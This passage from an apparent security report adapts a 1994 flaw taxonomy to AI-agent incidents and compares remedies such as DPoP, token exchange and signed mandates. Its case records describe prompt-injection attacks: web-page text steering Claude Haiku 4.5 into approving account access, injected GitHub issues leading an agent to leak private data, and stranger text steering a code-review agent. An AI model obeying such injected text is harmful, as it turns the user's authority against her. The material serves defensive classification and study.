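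These fields describe an event, while the 1994 scheme classifies flaws and this report has kept attackers' techniques out of the flaw field. The additions are therefore fields in the record and not a fourth axis. An analyst who counts flaws by these fields should say which attack or demonstration supplied the entries, and should expect a measured rate to go out of date when the model changes.

Designation can also have more than one source. In the near-miss control, the user's task named one account and the page named another. The record should give the source of the value the agent submitted, which for Claude Haiku 4.5 was the page.

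### The consent grant with and without the fields

The record below classifies Hossen's consent scenario with Claude Haiku 4.5, from the viewpoint of a company that runs both the agent and the service. It assumes a requirement that an agent may grant access to an account only if the user named that access in the task.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | The service completed any approval sent in the user's session, without comparing it with her task |
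| Genesis | Inadvertent: identification and authentication? |
| Time of introduction | Development: requirements |
| Found in, introduced in, fixable in | Authorization server |
| *Added:* authority from | The user, through her signed-in session |
| *Added:* designation from | The author of the note, through a link to a waiting request |
| *Added:* model's choice | Necessary. June 2026: 10 of 10 without a defence (69.2% to 100%); 7 of 10 with an instruction to the model (34.8% to 93.3%) |

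Without the last three rows, the classes could equally describe a server that lets one customer approve requests for another customer's account. A developer would fix that flaw by checking whether the signed-in user has the right to approve. That check would not help here, because she does have the right. The last three rows show that someone else originated the request made with her authority, so the service has to compare the request with what she asked for.

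By the repair test, the scenario contains a second flaw, because text on the page still steered the agent in every attack run with the service's check in place. This flaw is in the agent runtime, and its proposed genesis is intentional but non-malicious. It could still do harm, because in 49 of the 53 blocked consent attacks the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access review. If she approves it herself, a check on agents' requests won't stop her. The entry for designation stays the same, since the author of the note still chose what the user approves.

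## Classifying a set of cases and testing agreement

Landwehr and colleagues wrote that "an unpopulated taxonomy teaches us little", and they filled theirs with 50 flaws. The table below classifies ten flaws from the cases in earlier sections. A question mark shows doubt, as before, and a dash marks an empty field.

| Flaw | Genesis | Time | Found in | Authority from | Designation from | Model's choice |
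|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Context.ai: a computer with company credentials could run an untrusted download | – | – | Staff computer (1994 classes) | The employee, through saved logins | The malware's makers | Not necessary |
| B. Context.ai: an intruder could obtain usable OAuth tokens | – | Development: design? | Credential store | Users, through OAuth tokens | The intruder | Not necessary |
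| C. Vercel: a standing grant gave an outside application broad permissions | Intentional, non-malicious? | Operation: consent | Authorization server | The employee, through the grant | The intruder | Not necessary |
| D. Vercel: customers' variables stayed readable by default | Intentional, non-malicious | Development: design | Credential store | Vercel, through an employee's account? | The intruder | Not necessary |
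| E. Drift: an intruder could obtain working OAuth tokens | – | Development: design? | Credential store | Customers, through OAuth tokens | The thieves | Not necessary |
| F. Nx: a workflow ran any commands in a pull request's title | Inadvertent: validation | Maintenance | Privileged utility (1994 classes) | The Nx project, through the workflow's permissions | The pull request's author | Not necessary |
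| G. Shai-Hulud: a package contained code that copies itself | Malicious: virus | Operation: software change? | Plug-in distribution channel | The developer, through npm and GitHub tokens | The worm's author | Not necessary |
| H. GitHub MCP: one agent could read strangers' issues, reach private data and write in public | Intentional, non-malicious? | Operation: consent? | Agent runtime? | The user, through a token covering private repositories | The issue's author | Necessary; not measured |
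| I. "Comment and Control": a stranger's text could steer Anthropic's review agent | Intentional, non-malicious | Development: design | Agent runtime | The repository's owner, through credentials in the agent's environment | The text's author | Necessary; not measured |
| J. OpenClaw: the command policy judged commands by their text | Inadvertent: validation | Development: design | Agent runtime | – | – | – |

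Record J describes the premise that Suwansathit and colleagues found behind a family of advisories. Its last three fields are empty because they describe an event, and the record doesn't concern a particular attack. Record I covers only one of the three agents in "Comment and Control", because each has a different maker and needs its own record.

### The hardest assignments

Records H and I both involve injected instructions, but the flaws entered at different times. In record I, Anthropic designed its review agent to read pull requests while it had access to credentials, so everyone who installed the agent got the flaw. In record H, the user introduced the flaw when she connected an agent, GitHub's tool server and a token that covered her private repositories. An analyst working for the agent's vendor would classify record H differently, as a flaw introduced during design, because the runtime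 lets text steer whatever tools the user adds.

The genesis of record J is also debatable, because someone at OpenClaw chose to recognise commands by their text. But nobody meant to leave the gaps, so the flaw is inadvertent, like the gaps in lists of forbidden commands. Vercel, by contrast, knew that customers' variables would stay readable.

Record F is hard to classify by location because none of the eight parts of an agent deployment includes a software project's release workflow. An inspector would find the flaw in that workflow, so the credential store is the wrong choice even though the attackers went on to steal a publishing token. The 1994 class for privileged utilities fits, because the workflow was a shared program that ran with the project's own permissions.

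### Genesis crossed with location

Separate counts for each axis hide any relationship between the axes. Landwehr and colleagues therefore drew scatter plots. One places every case by location and genesis and uses a symbol for the time of introduction. Three others each pair two of the axes, with larger circles for combinations that have more cases. Ten cases fit in a small table:

| Genesis | Credential store | Authorization server | Agent runtime | Distribution channel | 1994 classes | Total |
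|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (G) | 0 | 1 |
| Intentional, non-malicious | 1 (D) | 1 (C) | 2 (H, I) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Inadvertent | 0 | 0 | 1 (J) | 0 | 1 (F) | 2 |
| Unclassified | 2 (B, E) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (A) | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

On the time axis, five flaws entered during development, one during maintenance and three during operation, and one has no date.

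The largest group is choices made without malicious intent in the parts that store, grant or use authority. If a large and representative collection had the same pattern, an organisation might gain more from reviewing its defaults and grants than from more code review. Two of the three flaws in credential stores have no genesis class in the table because neither Context.ai nor Salesloft has explained how its product stored tokens.

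Part of the pattern comes from the classification rules. Records H and I are in the intentional row because this report proposes that class for flaws that let text steer an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorted 284 attacks on agents into eight classes and found that all 19 backdoor attacks waited for a trigger and all 18 multi-agent attacks spread from agent to agent. It likewise warns that these results partly reflect how it defined the two classes.

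### Why ten chosen cases cannot show frequencies

Even a random sample of ten flaws would show very little about how common each type is. If four of the ten were intentional but non-malicious, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 12% to 74%.

These ten cases were chosen because they had useful public accounts or tested the scheme, so they are not a random sample, and four come from a single breach. Replacing one record can change the totals noticeably. For example, using the planted script from the Nx incident instead of the workflow would raise the malicious count from one to two. The 1994 plots have the same weakness. In the plot of genesis against location, the largest circle represents six of the hand-picked personal-computer viruses, all in start-up code.

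A bigger collection doesn't remove the bias. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public disclosures about AI agents and found real harm in 184 of them, or 38%. That share depends mainly on how the cases came to light:

| How the case came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
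| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records involving real harm would fall even if agents were no safer. A few prolific publishers also lower the share. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% without the ten largest sources.

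Nearly a fifth of the registry's records are failures with no attacker, like the PocketOS deletion, but none of the ten cases in the table above is a failure of this kind.

Counts of flaws also don't reflect the number of victims. Vercel says that the compromise of Context.ai's application (record B) potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations. It counts once, the same as record C, which concerns one employee's grant.

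### Whether the classes are clear enough

A scheme that two analysts can't apply in the same way would be a larger problem than the sample. Aslam, Krsul and Spafford argue in *Use of A Taxonomy of Security Faults* that the categories in Landwehr's taxonomy are too generic for unambiguous classification and that it lacks clear criteria for choosing among them.

Their own scheme has a list of yes-or-no questions for each class. For example, a fault is a race condition if an attacker exploits it in the interval between two operations, and an environment fault if it results from an interaction between modules that each work correctly. The environment fault class fits record H better than any of Landwehr's classes, because every component in the GitHub demonstration worked as intended.

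A set of questions can still put one flaw in more than one class. Aslam and his coauthors use xterm, the program that Bishop and Bailey classified in several ways, as an example of a synchronization error. But they also ask whether a fault resulted from writing to a file outside the subject's access domain, and for xterm that answer could also be yes. The genesis procedure in this report avoids such ties by stopping at the first question that fits, so the order of the questions can decide the class.

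Krsul (1998), in *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, sets four requirements for any property that an analyst uses to classify:

- **Objectivity:** the analyst can observe the property in the object and doesn't have to supply it from her own judgment.
- **Determinism:** there is a clear procedure for finding its value.
- **Repeatability:** several people who work independently agree on the value.
- **Specificity:** the value is unique and unambiguous.

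Krsul argues that genesis in Landwehr's scheme is neither objective nor specific, because analysts have no procedure for determining it. The ordered questions answer part of this objection by supplying a procedure, but genesis is still not objective. An analyst has to infer what someone knew from traces such as the wording of a consent screen, and sometimes there are no traces. Krsul also criticises Howard's taxonomy for starting with the type of attacker, which was known for only 0.8% of the attacks it was meant to cover. Genesis could be determined more often in this set, but three of the ten flaws still have no genesis class.

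### Cohen's kappa

Repeatability is the easiest of the four requirements to test. Two analysts classify the same cases from the same documents, and neither sees the other's answers until both have finished. The percentage of matching answers is too generous a measure, because two people who guessed would sometimes agree. *Cohen's kappa*, which *SoK* (2026) describes as a common quality measure in building taxonomies, corrects for this:

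κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each analyst used each class. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two analysts assign genesis to 20 flaws. The numbers are invented:

| Analyst 1 ↓ / Analyst 2 → | Malicious | Intentional, non-malicious | Inadvertent | Total |
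|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Intentional, non-malicious | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Inadvertent | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 8 | 20 |

The agreements lie on the diagonal: 5 + 4 + 5 = 14, so *p*ₒ = 14/20 = 0.70. For chance agreement, multiply the two analysts' totals for each class, add the products and divide by 20²:

*p*ₑ = (6 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 8) / 400 = 136/400 = 0.34

κ = (0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.55

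On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a kappa of 0.55 is "moderate". With only 20 cases, though, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.85, or from "fair" to "almost perfect". Results from smaller tests are even less stable. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven items, and changing one rating would have moved kappa from 0.74 to 0.87. That study gave partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Without the credit, its kappa was 0.53. Genesis classes have no order, so an analyst should use unweighted kappa, which gives no partial credit.

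Kappa can also mislead when nearly every case belongs to one class. Suppose two analysts each mark one of 20 flaws as malicious, but pick different flaws. They agree on 18 cases, or 90%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. Truong-Le and colleagues had one field on which their coders agreed 98.98% of the time, yet kappa was about zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) attributes its near-zero and negative kappas largely to the same cause. Publishing the whole table of answers lets readers see whether a low kappa reflects real confusion or one rare class.

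The formula assumes that the same two people classify every case, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out. A team that divides the cases among its members needs a different measure, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

### Published figures on agreement

Nobody seems to have published a kappa for Landwehr's three axes. Truong-Le and colleagues report the closest figures for attacks on agents. Their two coders reached 0.75 when assigning attacks to the eight classes, but only 0.37 when identifying the component where each safeguard takes effect. The "fixable in" field of the case record requires a similar judgment, so analysts may struggle to fill it in consistently.

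The figure of 0.75 covers only attacks that both coders recorded. Between them they listed 367 attacks, but only 164 were on both lists. The larger disagreement was therefore about what to count as a separate attack. The procedure in this report probably has the same weakness, since its results depend on how an analyst splits an incident into flaws. In a fair test, the analysts would first list the flaws separately from the same reports, and then both classify one agreed list.

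Some higher agreement figures come from easier tests. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), two new annotators trained on 100 coding-agent failures and then reached kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 against the main author's labels. This is useful because it shows they had learned the author's reading of the classes, but people given only the written definitions might do worse. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026) reports a perfect 1.00 from one author who labelled the same 50 incidents twice, three days apart. This measures the author's consistency and can't show that anyone else would agree. Kumar and colleagues rightly published no agreement figure, because their second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels.

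Labels in public vulnerability databases give a larger, though less direct, test. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI tool to check the weakness type assigned to 15,556 vulnerabilities against the code and other evidence. The tool chose the same type as the database in 49.70% of cases. In another 31.37% the database's label was a defensible alternative, and in 3.63% it contradicted the evidence. The tool was right on 85 of 100 hand-labelled cases, and people who reviewed the 564 apparent contradictions confirmed 434. One recurring error in the database was labelling the consequence instead of the cause. For example, an encryption flaw caused by reusing a value meant to be used once was labelled "exposure of sensitive information".

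Classes that closely resemble other classes seem to produce the most errors. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort thousands of incidents and checked a sample by hand. The models were right 93% of the time when they chose prompt injection, but 13% of the time when they chose weaknesses in vector stores, which they confused with data poisoning.

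### What to do when agreement is low

An analyst should check which categories the disagreements involve before changing anything. In the invented example, five of the six disagreements are over whether a flaw was inadvertent or intentional but non-malicious. The overall kappa of 0.55 does not show that the analysts almost always agreed on which flaws were malicious.

One remedy is to merge the two classes, which would raise agreement to 19 of 20 cases and kappa to 0.88. But the merged class would have the same drawback as the label "misconfiguration", so merging makes sense only when knowing whether someone chose a setting wouldn't change what anyone does.

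Analysts can keep the distinction by sharpening the rule. They compare their reasons on the disputed cases, find where they diverged and write a rule for that point. They might decide, for instance, that a consent screen counts as evidence of knowledge only if it listed the permissions. In *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), an author and a language model agreed on 17 of 20 reports, and the three disagreements clustered at a single boundary, where a sharper rule would help most. After changing a rule, analysts need new cases for the next test because they have already discussed the old ones.

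Some disagreements will remain because both answers are reasonable, as with nearly a third of the database labels in the study by Nong and colleagues. The record should then keep both, with the less likely class in parentheses, as in the 1994 collection. Any count should be given as a range. In the table of ten flaws, only records D and I are firmly intentional but non-malicious. Records C and H have question marks, and A, B and E could also belong there, so the count is between two and seven. Kumar and colleagues also gave a range. They put the share of records with real harm at 33%, but moving all 113 records in which the agent's role was debatable one way or the other changed it to as little as 27% or as much as 42%.

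## From classes to remedies, and where another scheme serves better

Landwehr and colleagues built their taxonomy to show where effort against flaws should go. For a single agent flaw, genesis suggests what kind of remedy will last, time of introduction suggests when to apply it, and location suggests who can apply it. In record D, for example, Vercel made variables readable by default during design and controlled the store, so the remedy was for Vercel to change the default, which it did.

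The table matches common results to remedies. The matches are proposals made here.

| What the record shows | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted code, which arrived through a distribution channel | Supply-chain checks | Shai-Hulud, postmark-mcp |
| Someone chose broad access for convenience, at consent or issue | Narrower scopes and expiry dates | The "Allow All" grant to Context.ai |
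| A credential store holds tokens that work for anyone who copies them | Tokens bound to a key | Salesloft Drift |
| An agent passes on authority, and the service can't trace it to the user | Token exchange that names both user and agent | A sub-agent that files tickets |
| A programmer made a mistake in a check | Code review and testing | The Nx workflow that ran commands in titles |

To guard against hostile code in a supplier's package, an organisation can pin each package to an exact version and a hash of its contents, so that the package doesn't change until someone approves an update. Reviewing its own code won't protect it from this kind of attack. It can also wait before installing new releases. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious Nx versions, which were available for four hours, but waiting helps only if someone else finds the hostile code in the meantime. Checking provenance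 would have exposed the Nx packages but not the TanStack ones. For publishers, Ganesan proposes that a person approve every release, so that a worm with a stolen token can't publish on its own.

For broad grants, a narrower scope limits what an application can do today, and an expiry date removes access that everyone has forgotten. Surapani and colleagues discuss *just-in-time provisioning*, in which a system issues authority only when a particular action requires it. This creates a circular problem, because the agent needs a credential to request a credential. They solve it by giving the running program an identity with no authority to act, then issuing that authority after checking the user, the policy and the requested call.

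### Binding a token to a key: DPoP

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to make a copied token useless by itself. The client application creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. It then works as follows:

1. When the client application requests a token, it attaches a *proof*, a short message signed with the private key.
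2. The authorization server issues an access token tied to the matching public key.
3. For every later request, the client application signs a new proof. The proof covers the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
4. The resource server checks the signature and checks that the key is the one tied to the token. If either check fails, it refuses the request.

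If Drift's tokens had worked this way, thieves would have had to copy the private keys as well as the tokens to use them from their rented servers. Secure hardware can prevent keys from being exported, but Fett and colleagues warn that an intruder who runs code inside the client application can still have it sign new proofs while it is online. The intruder can also prepare future-dated proofs and take them away to use later. A server can block future-dated proofs by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the server supplied, but this protection is optional.

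A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the request body. In a typical mail API, the body contains the recipient and the text, so the proof for a message to the employee's manager would look much like the proof for a message to a stranger. Encryption normally stops outsiders from changing the body in transit, but it doesn't help when the agent itself has entered the wrong recipient.

DPoP does not protect against injected instructions, because the runtime holds the private key and signs whatever request the model produced. Surapani and colleagues note that all credentials of this kind prove control of a key, but not that the model chose the tool for an authorized purpose. DPoP also applies only to OAuth tokens, so the fixed API key in the employee's ticket server would stay as easy to steal as before.

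### Naming the user and the agent: Token Exchange

Suppose the employee's assistant hands the ticket to a sub-agent, and her employer runs one authorization server for all the programs involved. If the sub-agent uses a shared key, the ticket service can't tell who wanted the ticket. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request that trades one token for another and can keep both names:

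1. The sub-agent sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which identifies the employee, and an *actor token*, which identifies the sub-agent. It also names the service it wants to call and the scope it needs.
2. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this sub-agent may act for this employee. The subject token can itself contain a statement of who may do so.
3. The authorization server issues a new token for the ticket service, with the employee as subject and the sub-agent as actor.
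4. The ticket service reads both names and applies its rules.

In this invented example, `sub` identifies the employee, the outer `act` identifies the program now acting for her, and the inner `act` identifies the assistant that passed the work on:

```
{
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "scope": "tickets.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ticket-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "mail-assistant" }
  }
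}
```

The actor token is optional. Without it, the new token lets the sub-agent impersonate the employee and identifies only her to the ticket service. Jones and colleagues allow both arrangements, so an analyst cannot conclude that an organisation keeps its delegation chains just because it uses token exchange.

Even when the chain is complete, the ticket service must not base an access decision on earlier actors, which are "informational only" under the standard. If the employer learns that an attacker controls the mail assistant, the service may log the assistant's name from the inner `act` but may not refuse the request because of it. The authorization server would have to refuse the exchange instead.

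Cancelling the employee's original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that programs obtained with it. Jones and colleagues treat each token exchange as a one-time event and leave it to deployments to pass revocations on. A deployment that doesn't pass them on has a revocation flaw at every exchange.

Systems also describe actors differently. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) proposes a common format because existing specifications don't define a consistent one across the types of token that carry this information.

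Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object to the approach itself because a token's contents stay fixed once a server issues it, while an agent may attempt actions that nobody listed in advance or continue after circumstances change. They would record each delegation as a relationship with conditions that the system rechecks at every request. An employee could then let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent runs inside the company network. This would also help with permissions that become outdated during a long task, although every service involved would need access to the current record of delegations.

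### Spelling out the task: Rich Authorization Requests

A scope such as `mail.send` permits any message to any recipient. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, let the client application ask for something much more specific, such as permission to transfer 45 euros to one merchant. If the employee asked her assistant to send the summary to her manager, the request could contain:

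```
{
  "type": "company_mail",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "manager@example.com"
}
```

The fields `type` and `actions` come from the standard. The mail service would define `recipient` itself, along with the meaning of the type. The request then goes through four steps:

1. The client application sends one or more such objects to the authorization server.
2. The authorization server rejects any type or field it doesn't know, and asks the user to approve the rest. She may approve less than the application requested, or fill in a detail such as which bank account it may see.
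3. The authorization server issues a token and makes the approved details available to the resource server.
4. The resource server enforces those details on each call.

The mail service would now refuse a message to the contractor in the broken-printer thread, even if the model requested it.

Developers can still grant too much by accident, because every action listed in an object applies to every data type listed in it. An object that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations. An application that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate objects.

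Software also cannot easily tell whether one request is narrower than another, because permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore define no general method of comparison and advise authorization servers not to rely on simply comparing the objects. This limits the standard's use in delegation chains, where each hop should narrow the authority it passes on. A client application also may not know which types a service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June, proposes a way for it to find out without a private agreement between developers.

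The largest gap is between the user's English sentence and the structured request that a person or program must write from it. If the model writes the request after reading the mailbox, a stranger's message may influence which recipient it fills in. In Hossen's experiment, the service received its list of authorized actions before the agent read any page, and that order seems essential here too.

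### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026, Ganesan proposed a design that combines these standards with the idea behind passkeys. A passkey is a login credential with a separate key pair for each website. The user's device keeps the private key, often in secure hardware, and the browser determines which site is requesting the login. A fake site therefore can't collect a login that works on the real one. Agents can't use passkeys directly because each login requires a gesture from a person.

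Ganesan's *authenticator* is a separate program that holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, with one key for each agent and service. The model and the programs it starts have no access to the keys. The runtime takes the destination of each request from the live network connection, as a browser does, so the model can request an action but can't control which service the signature is valid for.

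A person sets the agent's limits in a *mandate*, a statement she signs with her own passkey. It lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and an expiry date. When the agent requests an action, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's device, and her approval covers only that action. The authenticator then signs. The service verifies the signature, the destination, the mandate and any approval, then issues a short-lived token that DPoP ties to the agent's key. If the agent delegates, the sub-agent's mandate must be a subset of the agent's.

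Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements of speed, ease of use or security. The security analysis is informal, and Ganesan judges how the design should handle past incidents. For example, Ganesan expects the design to contain the GitHub MCP attack because the mandate would list the repositories the agent may use. That works if the mandate lists only the public repository, but a developer who wants help across several projects would probably include the private ones too. The injected issue could then direct the agent to copy from one repository to another. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker who controls text can still misuse any service the mandate permits.

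On ordinary laptops, the authenticator has to rely on a software check that an administrator-level intruder can defeat, because most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. People may also stop reading approval requests, as they do with the prompts that runtimes already show.

### Four failure classes set against the three axes

Ganesan derives the design from four *failure classes*, found in five incidents that this report also discusses. The table gives the most likely entries for each class on the adapted axes.

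| Failure class | Genesis | Time | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ambient bearer secrets: nearby programs can read credentials that work anywhere | Intentional, non-malicious, or inadvertent | Development: design, or operation: issue | Credential store |
| F2, in-agent controls: safeguards run inside the process they should restrain | Inadvertent: identification and authentication, or domain | Development: design | Agent runtime |
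| F3, over-broad scope: a credential permits more, or lasts longer, than the task requires | Intentional, non-malicious, or inadvertent | Operation: consent, issue or revocation | Authorization server |
| F4, missing attribution: a service can't tell the agent from the user or link an action to whoever authorized it | Inadvertent? | Development: requirements, or operation: delegation | Authorization server, or agent-to-agent channel |

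An analyst who knows the failure class can usually guess the location but not the genesis. F3, for example, covers both users who knowingly picked the widest token and users who never saw a narrower option. However, the failure classes lead more directly to a technical remedy, since key binding addresses F1 and a mandate addresses F3.

The failure classes do not cover planted code. Ganesan identifies the root cause of Shai-Hulud as long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine, whereas record G describes the hostile code in the package. Both are flaws under the repair test, because shortening the life of the tokens would leave the code in the package, and removing the code would leave the tokens exposed to the next thief. An analyst therefore needs the failure classes to identify the token problem and record G to identify the supply-chain problem.

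### NIST's work on agent identity

The US government has not yet finished a standard for how organisations should identify their AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on such guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues described the center's output on agents as a concept paper with five focus areas and no implementation guidance. They also list an AI Agent Standards Initiative that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started in February. By November, according to Ganesan, the cybersecurity center had begun a project on the identity of software and AI agents, and there was a summary of the comments on its concept paper.

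An organisation that wants to act now has to combine existing pieces. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guides and rated only WIMSE/SPIFFE as ready for production. This pair of related efforts gives each running program a short-lived identity but doesn't determine what the program may do.

### One flaw in five schemes

Several existing schemes could classify the same flaws. A fair comparison needs one flaw, and the broad token in the GitHub MCP demonstration is a good choice because Ganesan treats it as the root cause. (Record H covers a wider combination of conditions, not the token alone.)

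| Scheme | Entry for the broad token | Job it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted 1994 scheme | Inadvertent: identification and authentication?; operation: issue?; authorization server | Tracing origins |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | Ranking risks |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges | Repairing code |
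| MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS | None for the token; techniques for the attack | Detecting intrusions |
| 2026 cross-dimensional taxonomy | Credential/Authority Abuse | Finding gaps in testing |

The adapted scheme leaves two question marks, one on genesis and one on time of introduction. The genesis is classed as inadvertent under the rule for broad settings, because no evidence shows that anyone knew of a narrower token and rejected it. The time of introduction is classed as issue, but it would be consent if the user approved exactly the access that the token carried.

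OWASP (2025) published its agentic list that December, with input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners and companies. OWASP describes it as a guide to the most critical risks, which makes it useful to a manager deciding what to discuss first. The token falls under ASI03, a wide category. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* includes both inherited tokens and attackers who register a fake agent under a trustworthy name. It recommends credentials limited by task and time, authorization for each action, and signed statements of intent. (PointGuard AI sells products for this purpose.) An inherited token and a fake agent need different repairs, so an engineer can't tell from the label alone what to change. The injected issue would go under a separate category, ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack.

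The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has an entry, CWE-250, for a product that performs an operation with more privilege than it needs. This describes an agent that reads public issues with a token that also gives access to private repositories. CWE also has an entry for the confused deputy, CWE-441, which Landwehr's 1994 taxonomy lacks. An engineer can look up typical causes and repairs in either entry. CWE fits less well when the product works as designed and a user's choice of token creates the exposure, because there may be no code to repair, as Invariant Labs found with GitHub's tool server.

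ATT&CK and ATLAS list attackers' actions, so an analyst can use them to classify an attack that exploits a token with too much access, but not the flaw itself. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry for indirect prompt injection, and ATT&CK has one for collecting data from information repositories. A security team can use these two entries together to decide what to watch for, such as an agent that reads a private repository and soon afterwards writes to a public one. The OpenClaw study also used ATT&CK's stages to follow attacks through a system.

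**The cross-dimensional taxonomy.** Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and described 32 families of threats by four properties. For "Credential/Authority Abuse", these are:

- **Affected surface:** action and tools, and infrastructure
- **Boundary crossed:** between the agent and a tool or service
- **Security property violated:** integrity of actions and authorization, and confidentiality
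- **Architecture tested:** a single agent

This entry describes the path and effect of the attack better than the adapted scheme does. It can't record how or when the flaw entered, and its labels deliberately omit the order of events. Two analysts could also choose different families, because the broad token might fit "Privilege/Agency Escalation" equally well and token theft appears under two families. Baek and colleagues allow overlaps, which suits a map of the field but makes counting harder.

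Their fourth property records where researchers have tested an attack, which makes the taxonomy useful for planning experiments. They caution that a missing label doesn't mean a system is safe. Of the 22 attack studies they examined closely, 16 used single agents and six used groups. Most of the work concerned prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and tools. Someone choosing what to test next could start with attacks on human oversight, which those studies covered less.

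### The case for using an existing scheme

Most teams that handle a single incident should probably use CWE and OWASP's list rather than the adapted scheme. The user of the broad token needs a narrower token whether or not she chose the broad one deliberately. Working out what she knew takes time, and the evidence often doesn't exist, as with the three of the ten flaws classified earlier that have no genesis class.

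Existing schemes also have a shared vocabulary. Public vulnerability entries carry CWE numbers, many security products label their alerts with ATT&CK techniques, and an analyst at another company will recognise both. Nobody outside this report uses its subdivisions of operation or its eight parts of an agent deployment, and nobody has tested whether two analysts would apply them the same way. Researchers have at least measured the reliability of CWE labels, though the study of 15,556 vulnerabilities found problems with it.

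The adapted scheme is worth the effort when an organisation has many records and must divide a budget between checking suppliers, changing defaults and reviewing code. Suppose it has 40 flaws under CWE-250. If most arose because people didn't know that narrower tokens existed, a clearer page for creating tokens may prevent the next ones. If people knew but chose the broad token because the narrow one kept interrupting their work, a clearer page will change little, and the organisation should make the narrow token easier to use. CWE-250 is the right label in both cases, so the analyst can keep it and add genesis and time only for the flaws on which such a decision depends.
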